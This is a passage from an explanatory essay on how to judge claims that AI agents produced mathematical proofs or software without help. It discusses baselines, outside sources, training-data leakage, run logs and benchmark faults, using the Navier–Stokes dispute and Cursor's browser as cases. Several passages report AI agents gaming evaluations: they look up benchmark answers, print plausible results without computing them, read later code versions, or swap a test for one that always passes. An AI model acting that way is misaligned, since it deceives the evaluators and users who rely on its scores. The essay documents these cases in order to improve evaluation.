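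It also matters whether other people can use what is in the proofs. The equation that Lander and Parkin found answered Euler's question but gave mathematicians no method to use elsewhere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects much more from OpenAI's release. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he writes that mathematicians who understood "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers" could do all sorts of new things with them. This is an early impression, written within days of the release, but it suggests that the papers contain reusable ideas and not just lucky finds.

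### With tools, without tools and by plain search

Instead of arguing about whether code is reasoning, we can measure how much the agent added to the computing. This takes three runs on the same problems:

- the agent with its usual tools
- the same agent without tools, so that it has to do everything in text
- a plain search that gets as much computing as the agent used, including the computing that ran the model

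The plain search is the baseline, a simpler method given the same resources. The agent gets credit for its margin over the baseline. Suppose the agent solves 60 out of 100 problems with tools and 35 without them, while a plain search solves 20. The agent with tools solved 40 more problems than the search did with the same computing, and the tools added 25 to what the model could solve alone. If the plain search had solved 58, the agent's 60 would mostly show that the problems were easy to solve by search.

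The earlier cases come out very differently on this test.

| Case | What a plain search achieves | What the agent achieved | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery route | 212 km, if a short script calls the same library | 212 km | None |
| Curve seeds | Nothing, if it tries random 160-bit numbers | The origin of all five bounty seeds | Everything |
| Knuth's problem | Solutions for single values of m | A rule for every odd m | The general rule |

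A delivery agent with a margin of zero could still have been useful, because the manager may not have known that the library existed or how to call it. The agent saved the manager the work of finding and calling the library, but it didn't find a better route than existing software would have found.

Developers often publish the first two of these scores. When Google launched its Gemini 3 Pro model in November 2025, it gave results with and without tools for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, and for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields.

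| Test | Without tools | With tools | Tools allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 95.0% | 100% | Running code |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.5% | 45.8% | Running code and web search |

Much stronger models have appeared since, but the two rows show how to read such scores. On AIME, only code was available, so the five-point difference measures what code added. The model could already answer nearly everything without it, which left little room for improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, the 8.3-point difference combines the effects of code and looking things up, and the two scores aren't enough to separate those effects.

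Neither row includes a plain search, and one would be hard to add. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but a program can't check which is right until someone has understood the question and turned it into code. The full test works only where we can list the candidates and check them automatically, as with the curve seeds or Knuth's problem for a fixed m.

Testing an agent without its tools may also be unfair. A model trained to write programs may do badly without them, just as an accountant used to spreadsheets might struggle with a paper ledger. A low score without tools therefore shows that the agent depends on code, but it doesn't show that the code, rather than the model, solved the problem. Comparing the agent with a plain search is more informative for assigning credit.

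That comparison also has a weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as plain. Random guessing would never have found the curve seeds, but a search through the clock times of 1997 and 1998 finds them in an afternoon. Anyone who has seen the agent's answer can design a simple search that reaches it and then claim the agent added nothing. To prevent this, testers have to fix the baseline before the agent starts. Jaffe and Sherburn did this for the weakest standard in TasteVal, a deliberately simple solution they wrote by hand when they created each task.

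## Whether outside sources make a result aided

The delivery agent did no better than a short script because both called the same outside library. The agent also read a page of outside documentation, but took only the name of a command from it. In a report, "consulted external sources" could mean that an agent called a library, read documentation, or looked up the answer.

### Four kinds of outside source

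An agent can use other people's work in at least four ways:

- Reading background: it looks up definitions, documentation or standard theorems, and still has to work out how to solve the problem.
- Calling a published library: a program that other people wrote carries out part of the work.
- Adapting a known solution: it takes the solution to a similar problem and changes it to fit.
- Finding the answer: somebody has already solved this very problem, and the agent locates the solution.

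Suppose the delivery agent finds that a rival courier has published the best round trip through 38 of the 40 addresses. If the agent keeps the rival's order and adds the two missing addresses, it has 38 places to put the first and then 39 for the second. That leaves 1,482 routes to compare, instead of about 10<sup>46</sup>. The agent has adapted a known solution, and the rival did nearly all the work. If the rival's route had covered all 40 addresses, the agent could have just copied it.

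We can judge how much a source contributed by imagining handing it to a competent person and asking how much work would remain. A textbook on route planning would leave most of the work, while the rival's 38 addresses would leave a few minutes. The test doesn't always clearly separate aided from unaided results. Erdős problem 652 had no known solution, but one follows immediately from published results, so the agent's solving it was close to looking up the answer.

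| Use of outside work | If no person may step in | If the method must be new | If credit must be divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading background | Unaided | Can still be new | One general entry |
| Calling a published library | Unaided | New only if the decisive idea lies outside the library | An entry for the programmers |
| Adapting a known solution | Unaided | New only if the change was the hard part | A large share for the earlier solver |
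| Finding the answer | Looked up, not solved | Not new | Nearly everything for the earlier solver |

Under the operational reading, the line falls just above the bottom row, because that reading also requires that the agent did not already have the answer. People who want a new method draw the line higher, at a point that depends on the case, and people who divide credit don't need a line.

The views differ most on adapted solutions. In the second round of First Proof, three systems solved a problem by adapting a published proof, without human intervention. They were unaided on one view but not on another, so calling them "unaided" without explanation would have misled many readers. A developer should name the earlier solution whenever there is one.

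### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 Claude agents working in parallel had written a compiler for the C language. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors.

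Carlini called the result a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access and the compiler, written in the programming language Rust, used only Rust's standard library. But the project relied on GCC, a free C compiler that programmers have been improving since the 1980s.

Some of that help came from tests. The agents checked their work against existing test suites, including one that GCC's developers had written to catch mistakes in their own compiler. GCC also helped to locate errors. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini therefore changed the procedure:

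1. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, picked at random, with GCC, and the rest with Claude's compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault did not lie in Claude's share of the files.
3. If it failed, the script handed some of those files back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the suspects.

Halving the number of possible files with each test would find one bad file among 1,024 in ten tests. The agents could work on different bugs at once by using different random selections of files. They could use GCC to find where their compiler went wrong, but not to learn how to repair it.

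GCC also did part of the finished compiler's job. Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode on ordinary PC processors, and Claude's compiler could not make the code for this stage small enough, so it called GCC instead. It did not need to call GCC on the other two families of processors.

Carlini disclosed all of this, so critics mostly objected to his wording. In the software industry, a clean-room implementation is written by programmers who have never seen the original's code. The source code of GCC and of LLVM, its main free rival, has been public for decades, and Claude had very probably been trained on both. Cutting off the internet blocked outside sources during the run but not during training. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, considered the compiler real progress but compared it to a competent textbook implementation. He also thought some of its design suited the tests better than general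 use.

On the operational reading, Carlini's changes to the tests and scripts count against calling the result "unaided" more than the use of GCC does. Even an unaided result would not impress someone who wants a new method, because people have known how to write C compilers for half a century.

### Cursor's browser

The coding-tool company Cursor made a bolder claim in January 2026. Its engineer Wilson Lin had hundreds of agents work on "building a web browser from scratch". They ran for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Michael Truell, the chief executive, announced that the part of the browser that draws pages was "from-scratch". He listed among its components HTML parsing and a custom engine for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive.

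Programmers who opened the published code soon found that it listed several libraries from Servo, an open-source browser engine that began at Mozilla, including one that parsed HTML. A separate library, QuickJS, ran JavaScript. Critics also reported that the code did not compile, and Cursor fixed this within days.

Lin answered that the agents had chosen the libraries themselves, because his instructions had not specified which parts they had to write. He said they were using QuickJS temporarily while other agents worked on their own JavaScript engine. This is a good defence of the agents' autonomy, since a competent programmer would also choose a sensible library. It doesn't justify saying the browser was built "from scratch", which rules out using existing libraries in this way. The agents did write a great deal of the browser, and saying which parts they wrote would have been both accurate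 and impressive.

One of the critics, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes, then used a single agent to build a much smaller browser in about three days. It had roughly 20,000 lines of code and used no third-party Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system for tasks such as drawing text. It was much closer to "from scratch" than Cursor's browser, but much less "autonomous" because a person guided the agent throughout.

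### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Bloom's website listed the problems as open only because he did not know of those papers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

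Weil deleted the post. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck withdrew a similar one and explained that he had meant solutions in the literature. Days earlier, Bubeck had accurately described such a case, writing that GPT-5 had settled problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years before.

The misunderstanding came from the word "found", which mathematicians use whether they devise a proof or come across it in a journal. GPT-5's answers consisted of references to other people's papers, so the source of the proofs was not hidden. The search was also useful because it allowed Bloom to correct his list. Keyword searches can miss old papers, which often use different terms from the modern statement of a problem.

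This is the clearest case of an agent looking up an answer, and it led to a quick retraction because anyone could read the papers. A dispute over unpublished work is much harder to settle.

### What OpenAI and its rivals proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes dispute of September 2026 involved two groups working on closely related problems. For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

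Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f any outside force. Setting ν to zero gives the simpler Euler equations. In both cases mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, or "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time.

The official prize problem has four versions. Versions A and B have no outside force and require a proof that the flow always stays smooth. Versions C and D require finding a smooth starting flow and a smooth force that together lead to a breakdown. Proving any one of the four is enough.

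Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on such questions for about a year, using several models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In mid-August they obtained a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and by 22 August had verified it in Lean. They intended to spend longer on a readable version, but published on the night of 7 September because news of their progress had reached OpenAI. OpenAI announced its own results the next day.

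| Equations | Outside force | Who announced a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | Smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 7 September |
| Euler | None | OpenAI, 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI, 8 September |

So neither group had simply repeated the other's theorem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recognises Alpöge and Buckmaster's priority on the forced Euler equations and says that the company does not intend to claim the prize. Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that by November the pair and Matei Coiculescu had written a human-readable proof for the unforced Euler equations, with heavy help from AI.

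### The published strategy behind both proofs

Both groups drew heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Most specialists were using computer simulations to look for singularities. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Martínez-Zoroa developed a computer-free method in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, and by 2023 he and Córdoba had produced a singularity for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force.

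Their method builds the flow in layers. Tao (2026) explains that each new layer is a small, localised ripple, much finer than the flow beneath it. The coarser flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, just in time for the next layer to repeat the process. The ripples barely affect the coarser flow, which keeps the construction manageable.

Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. As a simplified picture, suppose that layer k needs a force shaped like the wave

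A<sub>k</sub> cos(2<sup>k</sup>x).

A smooth force must have derivatives of every order, and each time we differentiate this wave, its size grows by a factor of 2<sup>k</sup>. If A<sub>k</sub> = 1/4<sup>k</sup>, the waves and their slopes fade as k grows, but their second derivatives all have size 1, so the total is not smooth. If A<sub>k</sub> = 1/2<sup>k²</sup>, the derivatives of every order fade and the total is smooth. The ripples in the outside force must therefore shrink faster than any power of their wavelength while the flow still blows up. The two AI-assisted efforts achieved this, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not.

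The European Mathematical Society (2026) said that the solution by OpenAI's agents followed a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The agents could have read about that strategy, since they had a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's proof cites papers by the three mathematicians, but the company's announcement does not mention any of them. Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called the two the heroes of the story.

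The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore an adapted solution, though an extraordinary one. Specialists knew the strategy and which step was missing, but nobody had supplied that step. People who want a new method can credit the agents with the missing step, but not with the strategy.

### The rumour and the steering

OpenAI began the effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had not solved any at that point. OpenAI says it realised only later who the rumours were about.

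A rumour of this sort contains no mathematics, so it fits none of the four kinds of source, but it can still be valuable. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares it to a rumour that a program has an unknown security flaw, which may now be enough for others to find the flaw with agents. Someone who believes that a problem is within reach has a reason to keep paying for the search. Bubeck, who works on mathematics at OpenAI, put the cost in this case at several million dollars. Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems they tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

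Buckmaster suspected that more than a rumour had leaked. He said that almost nobody he knew of was trying to solve the prize problem with a smooth outside force, and that a model would not find this approach in a few days from the problem statement alone.

OpenAI offers an innocent explanation. It says it gave agents all the official versions of the problem, assigning A and B to some groups and C and D to others. A group with version C or D would look for a smooth force because the task asked for one, and the relevant papers were public. OpenAI says it also offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts.

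According to the same account, people steered the work. When OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes from other problems, it put the unforced Euler solution in their prompts. That solution had taken about 50 hours, so these agents had at most 38 of the effort's 88 hours left. OpenAI also switched them to a further-trained version of the model and used Codex to collect the ideas it passed between groups. Buckmaster recalled that OpenAI first told his side there was "very little human input", and that they learned more during a call. The follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so they may have contained no human mathematics, but because of them the effort as a whole can't be called "unaided".

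### Whether private drafts reached the model

The most serious question was whether OpenAI's model had trained on Buckmaster and Alpöge's Codex sessions or had access to them. Buckmaster said that the two had put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. When he asked OpenAI, it told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he said, got no answer.

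In a statement on 8 September, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, and said that they had accessed "no specific user data" to solve the problem. It added that, while unlikely, it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI went further the following evening, telling the *New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months, which include the August breakthrough, to have influenced the system, "including training". This denial is narrower than the earlier admission, which covered both men's use of OpenAI's products over any period.

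OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August, about two weeks after the breakthrough, so the drafts existed in time to be used in training, but the dates don't show whether they were. Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's usual rules either. By default, the company does not train on business customers' data, but people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

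Comparing the proofs might help. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after seeing the pair's papers that "the approaches appear to be different". The difference is clearest for the Euler equations, where the theorems themselves differ. For Navier–Stokes, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Both descriptions can be right, since two proofs can share a broad strategy and differ in nearly every detail.

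A shared strategy is weak evidence of copying here, because both sides could have taken it from the same published papers. Stronger evidence would be a shared detail that was in the private drafts but not in print, such as an unusual trick or, better still, a mistake.

Nobody has publicly produced such a match. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that the pair's private work had trained the model. Buckmaster agreed that there was no evidence but thought the method and timing strongly suggested that it had, according to 澎湃新闻's Chinese report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*. On the public record, the published papers and an enormous amount of computing are enough to explain OpenAI's proof. The suspicion is therefore unproven, but it is not unreasonable, since OpenAI first said it could not rule out an indirect influence.

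| Possible source | Kind | Did it reach OpenAI's effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng | Known solution to adapt | Yes, the proof cites them |
| The rumour | None of the four | Yes, through OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI's own Euler proof | Produced during the effort | Yes, in the agents' prompts |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster's drafts | Known solution to adapt | OpenAI denies it, and outsiders cannot check |

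The two sides also disagreed about authorship. Buckmaster said that Bubeck had wanted Alpöge removed as an author because he worked for Anthropic, and had asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public. Bubeck denied threatening him and said that his proposals were meant to help. He said his remark about Alpöge referred to the idea that Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, which Bubeck thought a rival's employee should not co-write.

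A similar complaint surfaced the same week. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun believe that GPT-6 Astra absorbed their ChatGPT conversations about a conjecture by Gromov and used them in one of the ten proofs OpenAI announced in August. Torres treats the two complaints as a possible pattern. But he relied on another person's summary of Thom's account, and both complaints are unproven, so neither confirms the other.

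### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Its main complaint is that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians value them as a way to gain understanding. The declaration does not name OpenAI or take a side on the Codex drafts.

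The signatories say that companies often announce solutions in a rush, without time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, and that this "raises severe attribution and plagiarism questions". The habit they criticise leads to missing credit even when nobody has taken private data. Over 7,000 people had signed within a week.

Tao's signature carried some weight because he had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before.

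Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, accepted much of the letter, including that there was a crisis, but did not accept that solving problems is merely a means to understanding. He wrote that many good mathematicians see understanding as a means to solving problems. Gowers disclosed that OpenAI had given him free and early access to models but had never paid him. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians have always revised their idea of understanding, and that it may take "a village" of them to interpret an AI's proof. Neither Gowers nor Nguyen disputes that the proof should cite the people whose ideas it uses.

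### Training data, the source that no run log shows

A run log can show that an agent opened a paper, but not what the model learned before the run. In training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of text and gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside it so that it predicts the text better. The model keeps the adjusted numbers but not the documents, so when it later produces an idea, the numbers don't identify which document, if any, the idea came from.

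An agent can get the answer to a problem, or much of it, from its training data. Researchers call this leakage, a term that also covers answers in the agent's files or on the web. The leaked text usually comes from the public internet, but it can also come from users' conversations if the developer trains on them. Removing names and account details from those conversations protects users' privacy but doesn't prevent leakage, because any proof a user wrote is still in the text.

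Willison complains that companies don't explain what it means to use customers' data "to improve model performance". The phrase could describe training a model on the text of conversations, which could give the model the mathematics in them, or only counting how often users were satisfied, which could not.

A good precaution is to test a model on problems newer than its training data. First Proof did this with unpublished results. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured leakage by writing more than a thousand new arithmetic word problems to match GSM8K, a popular test whose questions had long been online. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The best models did about as well on both.

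New problems are imperfect evidence because a problem posed last week may have a solution from 1981 that the model could rediscover, and a developer may update a model after its official cut-off date. For old problems such as Navier–Stokes, the nearest equivalent is to use an old model. OpenAI could take one that finished training before Alpöge and Buckmaster's breakthrough in mid-August and give it the same tools and prompts, leaving out anything produced since. If it found the proof, the drafts could not have been necessary, but we would learn little from a failure because an older model is also weaker. A fair attempt could cost millions of dollars.

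Developers can also search the training data. The simplest method is to look for runs of words that also appear in the answer. OpenAI used runs of 8 to 13 words in 2020 to check whether GPT-3 had seen the questions in its tests. This method catches copying but misses paraphrase. "The sum of two odd numbers is even" and "add a pair of odds and you get an even result" state the same fact but share no two consecutive words. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4 on those tests, and searches for matching words did not detect the reworded questions.

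A search by meaning would catch more, but it would also return many innocent matches. If OpenAI compared its Navier–Stokes proof with everything in the training data, the published papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would match, as they should. It would be more informative to look for steps of the proof that appear in Buckmaster and Alpöge's private drafts but in no public source. That would require the drafts, the proof and a record of which conversations went into training. Buckmaster and Alpöge have the drafts and OpenAI has the training record, but each side has reasons not to give its part to the other, so the search would need an independent examiner whom both trust.

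## How to word and check a claim

Comparing private drafts with a model's training data requires an examiner whom both sides trust, but most of the disputes so far didn't need one. Kevin Weil's post about ten Erdős problems would have misled far fewer people if it had mentioned that the solutions were in published papers. Cursor could have listed the existing libraries its browser used in one sentence. Developers can prevent most such misunderstandings by stating nine facts about a result, so that readers can apply their own view of "unaided".

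### Nine facts to state

The table shows what the manager in the delivery example could report, with a few invented details.

| Fact | Entry for the delivery route |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt | "Find the shortest round trip through these 40 addresses", with a file of distances |
| Tools and network access | Code interpreter, open web |
| Author of the scaffold | The agent's developer, who wrote it for general use |
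| Human messages during the run | None |
| Runs and failures | One run, which succeeded |
| Cost and time | $0.40, six minutes |
| Outside sources used | A route-planning library and one page of its documentation |
| Literature search afterwards | None, since the method is standard |
| Who checked the answer | A colleague of the manager, who added up the distances |

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions can come from the test, the scaffold and the company that provides the model. The manager typed one sentence, but the scaffold may have added several pages to the prompt. A developer should therefore publish everything the model received before its first action.

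The scaffold matters because it can contain answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used a scaffold that came with τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. Only after finishing the runs did the researchers discover that the scaffold's worked examples included questions from the test, and they had to discard the results.

The number of runs should include those the developer abandoned. If the developer tried many problems and announced only the ones the agent solved, the number should also include the attempts on the others.

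The date and a short description of the literature search are more useful than the word "new". "Two specialists searched for three days and found no earlier solution" remains true even if somebody finds the solution in a 1981 paper a week later. The entry for the checker should also state what that person checked. Adding up the distances confirms that the route is 212 kilometres long, but does not show whether a shorter route exists.

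The manager could write that an agent found a 212-kilometre route in a single run, without human messages, by calling a published route-planning library. From that sentence, a reader who holds any of the three views of "unaided" can decide whether the word applies.

### What each check can settle

Readers may not want to take these facts on trust. Each of the available checks leaves something open.

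| Check | Is the answer right? | Did people help? | Is the method new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the run log | Rarely settles it | Shows messages during the run | Shows which sources the agent opened |
| Rerunning from the published prompt | No | Can show that unpublished help was unnecessary | No |
| Removing one tool or source at a time | No | No | Shows whether the agent needed that source |
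| Reproducing the answer independently | Yes | No | No |
| Expert search for earlier solutions | No | No | Can refute novelty but not prove it |
| Lean proof | Yes, for the statement in Lean | No | No |

A Lean proof shows that a result is correct, but not whether an agent produced it autonomously or whether it is original. Lean would accept the same file whether an agent wrote it alone, ten mathematicians dictated it, or somebody copied it from a textbook.

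*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the related question of what mathematicians had gained from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 manuscripts at the moment of certification. A written proof has traditionally been both a record of the result and evidence that somebody understood it. Many mathematicians responded to the release by holding seminars and writing their own explanations, so they evidently thought there was still much to understand.

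### Reading the run log

A log is the best evidence of what happened during a run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covered 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, with agents built on nine models. Its researchers used a language model to search some of the logs for specific behaviours, then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. Some agents had looked up the benchmark answers online instead of solving the tasks. Others had written programs that printed a plausible result without calculating it. Someone who saw only the scores could mistake these runs for unaided successes, since nobody had intervened.

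The researchers found eight cases of looked-up answers. There may be more, because they checked by hand only the logs that the language model flagged, and the model may have missed some cases.

Kirgis and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the leaderboard, collected similar findings from other evaluators in May 2026. In some programming tests, for example, agents read later versions of the code they were supposed to repair. When the team studied the airline part of τ-bench, however, it found that the test had mostly underrated the agents. Half of its 50 tasks were faulty:

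- nine had an official answer that was inconsistent with the airline's policy
- eight gave ambiguous instructions
- eight had errors in the database or the grading

This study measured the chance that an agent passes the same task five times out of five. Across 13 models, that chance averaged 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. Leaving out the faulty tasks was likely to raise the score somewhat, because the team developed its criteria partly from tasks that agents nearly always failed. But the faults were real, because the team also checked each question by hand.

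Logs have limits as evidence. A long run can produce millions of tokens, which take a long time to read carefully, and a language model that reads them instead can make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing the model's judgements with human judgements on logs not used to develop the criteria. A log also leaves out what the agent's underlying model learned in training and what people discussed before the first instruction. A developer can also publish the log of a successful run and withhold the logs of failed ones.

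### Rerunning the agent

If other people give the agent the published prompt and the same tools, and it succeeds again, then no unpublished hint was essential. A failure is harder to interpret, because even ten in a row can be bad luck. After n failures and no successes, the highest success rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, comes from

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Ten failures put the upper limit on the success rate at 26%, so the original success could still have been fairly ordinary. Lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 failures.

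Outsiders may also be unable to recreate the original conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some companies replace the model behind a given name without telling users. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in one section of OSWorld, a test of agents that operate computers.

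Publication also makes a claim harder to check, because an agent with web access can now find the announced answer. A fair rerun has to use the original model, or another that finished training before the announcement, and block access to everything published since.

### Removing sources

Testers can also take away one tool or source at a time and see whether the agent still succeeds. This method can fail when two sources can replace each other. Suppose that a problem's solution is in both a paper and a forum post, and that testers get these results:

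| Sources available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Paper and forum post | 80% |
| Paper only | 80% |
| Forum post only | 80% |
| Neither | 5% |

The last row shows that the agent needed one of the two sources, even though removing either one alone makes no difference. Ten possible sources give 1,024 combinations, so testers usually can't try them all and have to decide which sources are likely to overlap.

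The surest way to keep an answer from an agent is to leave it unpublished. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) describes a mathematician named Cheng who finished a paper and, before releasing it, offered the project as a test for an AI system called Danus. Danus could not have looked up the finished paper, but it could still have benefited from Cheng's choice of a project that was known to work.

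### Searching for earlier work

The rediscovered Erdős proofs show why the search for earlier work should continue after a result is announced. People who check AI systems need to keep searching too. After finishing their analysis of τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues learned that Cuadron and colleagues had already found many of the same faults. They disclosed the overlap in a footnote and listed the differences between the two analyses in an appendix. Developers can do the same when somebody finds an older proof, since the agent's work may still contain something the older proof lacks.

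### A checklist for benchmarks

Claims about autonomy often rest on benchmark scores, and the benchmarks themselves can be wrong. Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find such faults. It has three parts:

- Task validity: an agent should be able to complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- Outcome validity: the grading should accept an answer if, and only if, the agent has completed the task.
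- Reporting: the benchmark's developers should publish the data and software, guard against leakage, acknowledge known faults, give the statistical uncertainty and compare the results with simple baselines.

The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The documentation for eight did not mention weaknesses in their design.

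Some of the faults were large enough to make a score meaningless. On the airline part of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, because some customers' requests were impossible and the correct response was to change nothing. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without doing the work. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but the agent didn't need the password to replace them with a test that always passed.

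The same airline test scored an idle agent too high and capable agents too low. Running a do-nothing baseline takes almost no effort and would have exposed the first error immediately.

The checklist is a guide to building tests, and none of its 13 reporting items covers human messages during a run or the number of abandoned runs. A developer who announces a single result therefore needs the nine facts as well.

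### How AI texts present their results

A text can contain the necessary facts and still leave a misleading impression through what it emphasises. In September 2026, Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared public accounts of AI results on 11 mathematical problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. They included the unit distance problem, Navier–Stokes and Erdős problem 728. The comparison had three steps:

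1. Ding trained programs to recognise six features of mathematical writing. To measure claims of closure, meaning claims that a problem is settled, one program learned to distinguish theorem papers from reviews by their words and two-word phrases.
2. Each AI text was compared with up to five human papers of similar length on the same problem, which gave 31 comparisons.
3. Ding divided each difference by the standard deviation of the human scores, a measure of how much they vary, and averaged the results with equal weight for each problem.

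| Feature | AI texts minus human papers, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of closure | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Links between fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Questions for later research | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explanation of methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

The AI texts put more emphasis on having settled the problem and less on how it was settled or under what assumptions. A reader needs those details to judge a claim of autonomy or novelty.

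But the evidence is weak. Five of the 11 problems had only one human paper, and a standard deviation needs at least two, so it's unclear how the formula could apply to them. The main analysis also relied on structured summaries of the AI results. When Ding used complete AI texts, which were available for five problems, the difference in claims of closure fell to 0.05, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.42. The measuring method changed as well, so we can't tell how much of the original difference came from the summaries.

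*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a paper about a method for training AI models, warns of the same danger, which it calls "closure failure", where a manuscript sounds settled before anyone has adequately verified its claims. People wrote only one section entirely by themselves, and it explains how they used AI for the rest. They inspected the theorem statements, experimental logs and claims of novelty by hand, and asked the agents to weaken or remove claims that weren't fully supported.

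The style of a proof is a poor substitute for such disclosure. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) used Euclid's *Elements* to compare which earlier results AI and human proofs rely on. The AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human ones, even when the prompts changed. An examiner might guess from such similarities that an AI wrote a proof, but a person could still have supplied its main idea.

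### Three claims rewritten

The first column below gives a short version of each claim, and the second gives a sentence that is accurate as far as the public record shows.

| Short headline | Accurate sentence |
|---|---|
| "Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins" | After an Anthropic employee posed the problem, Claude traced the seeds of five NIST curves to a standard random number generator in under half an hour, using a program it wrote and a published algorithm. |
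| "The rendering engine is from-scratch" | In about a week, AI agents wrote most of an experimental browser that used existing libraries to parse HTML and CSS and run JavaScript. |
| GPT-5.2 Pro solved an Erdős problem on its own | After a follow-up prompt, GPT-5.2 Pro extended its earlier argument to prove a clarified version of Erdős problem 728, using ideas close to earlier human work, and another AI system formalised the proof. |

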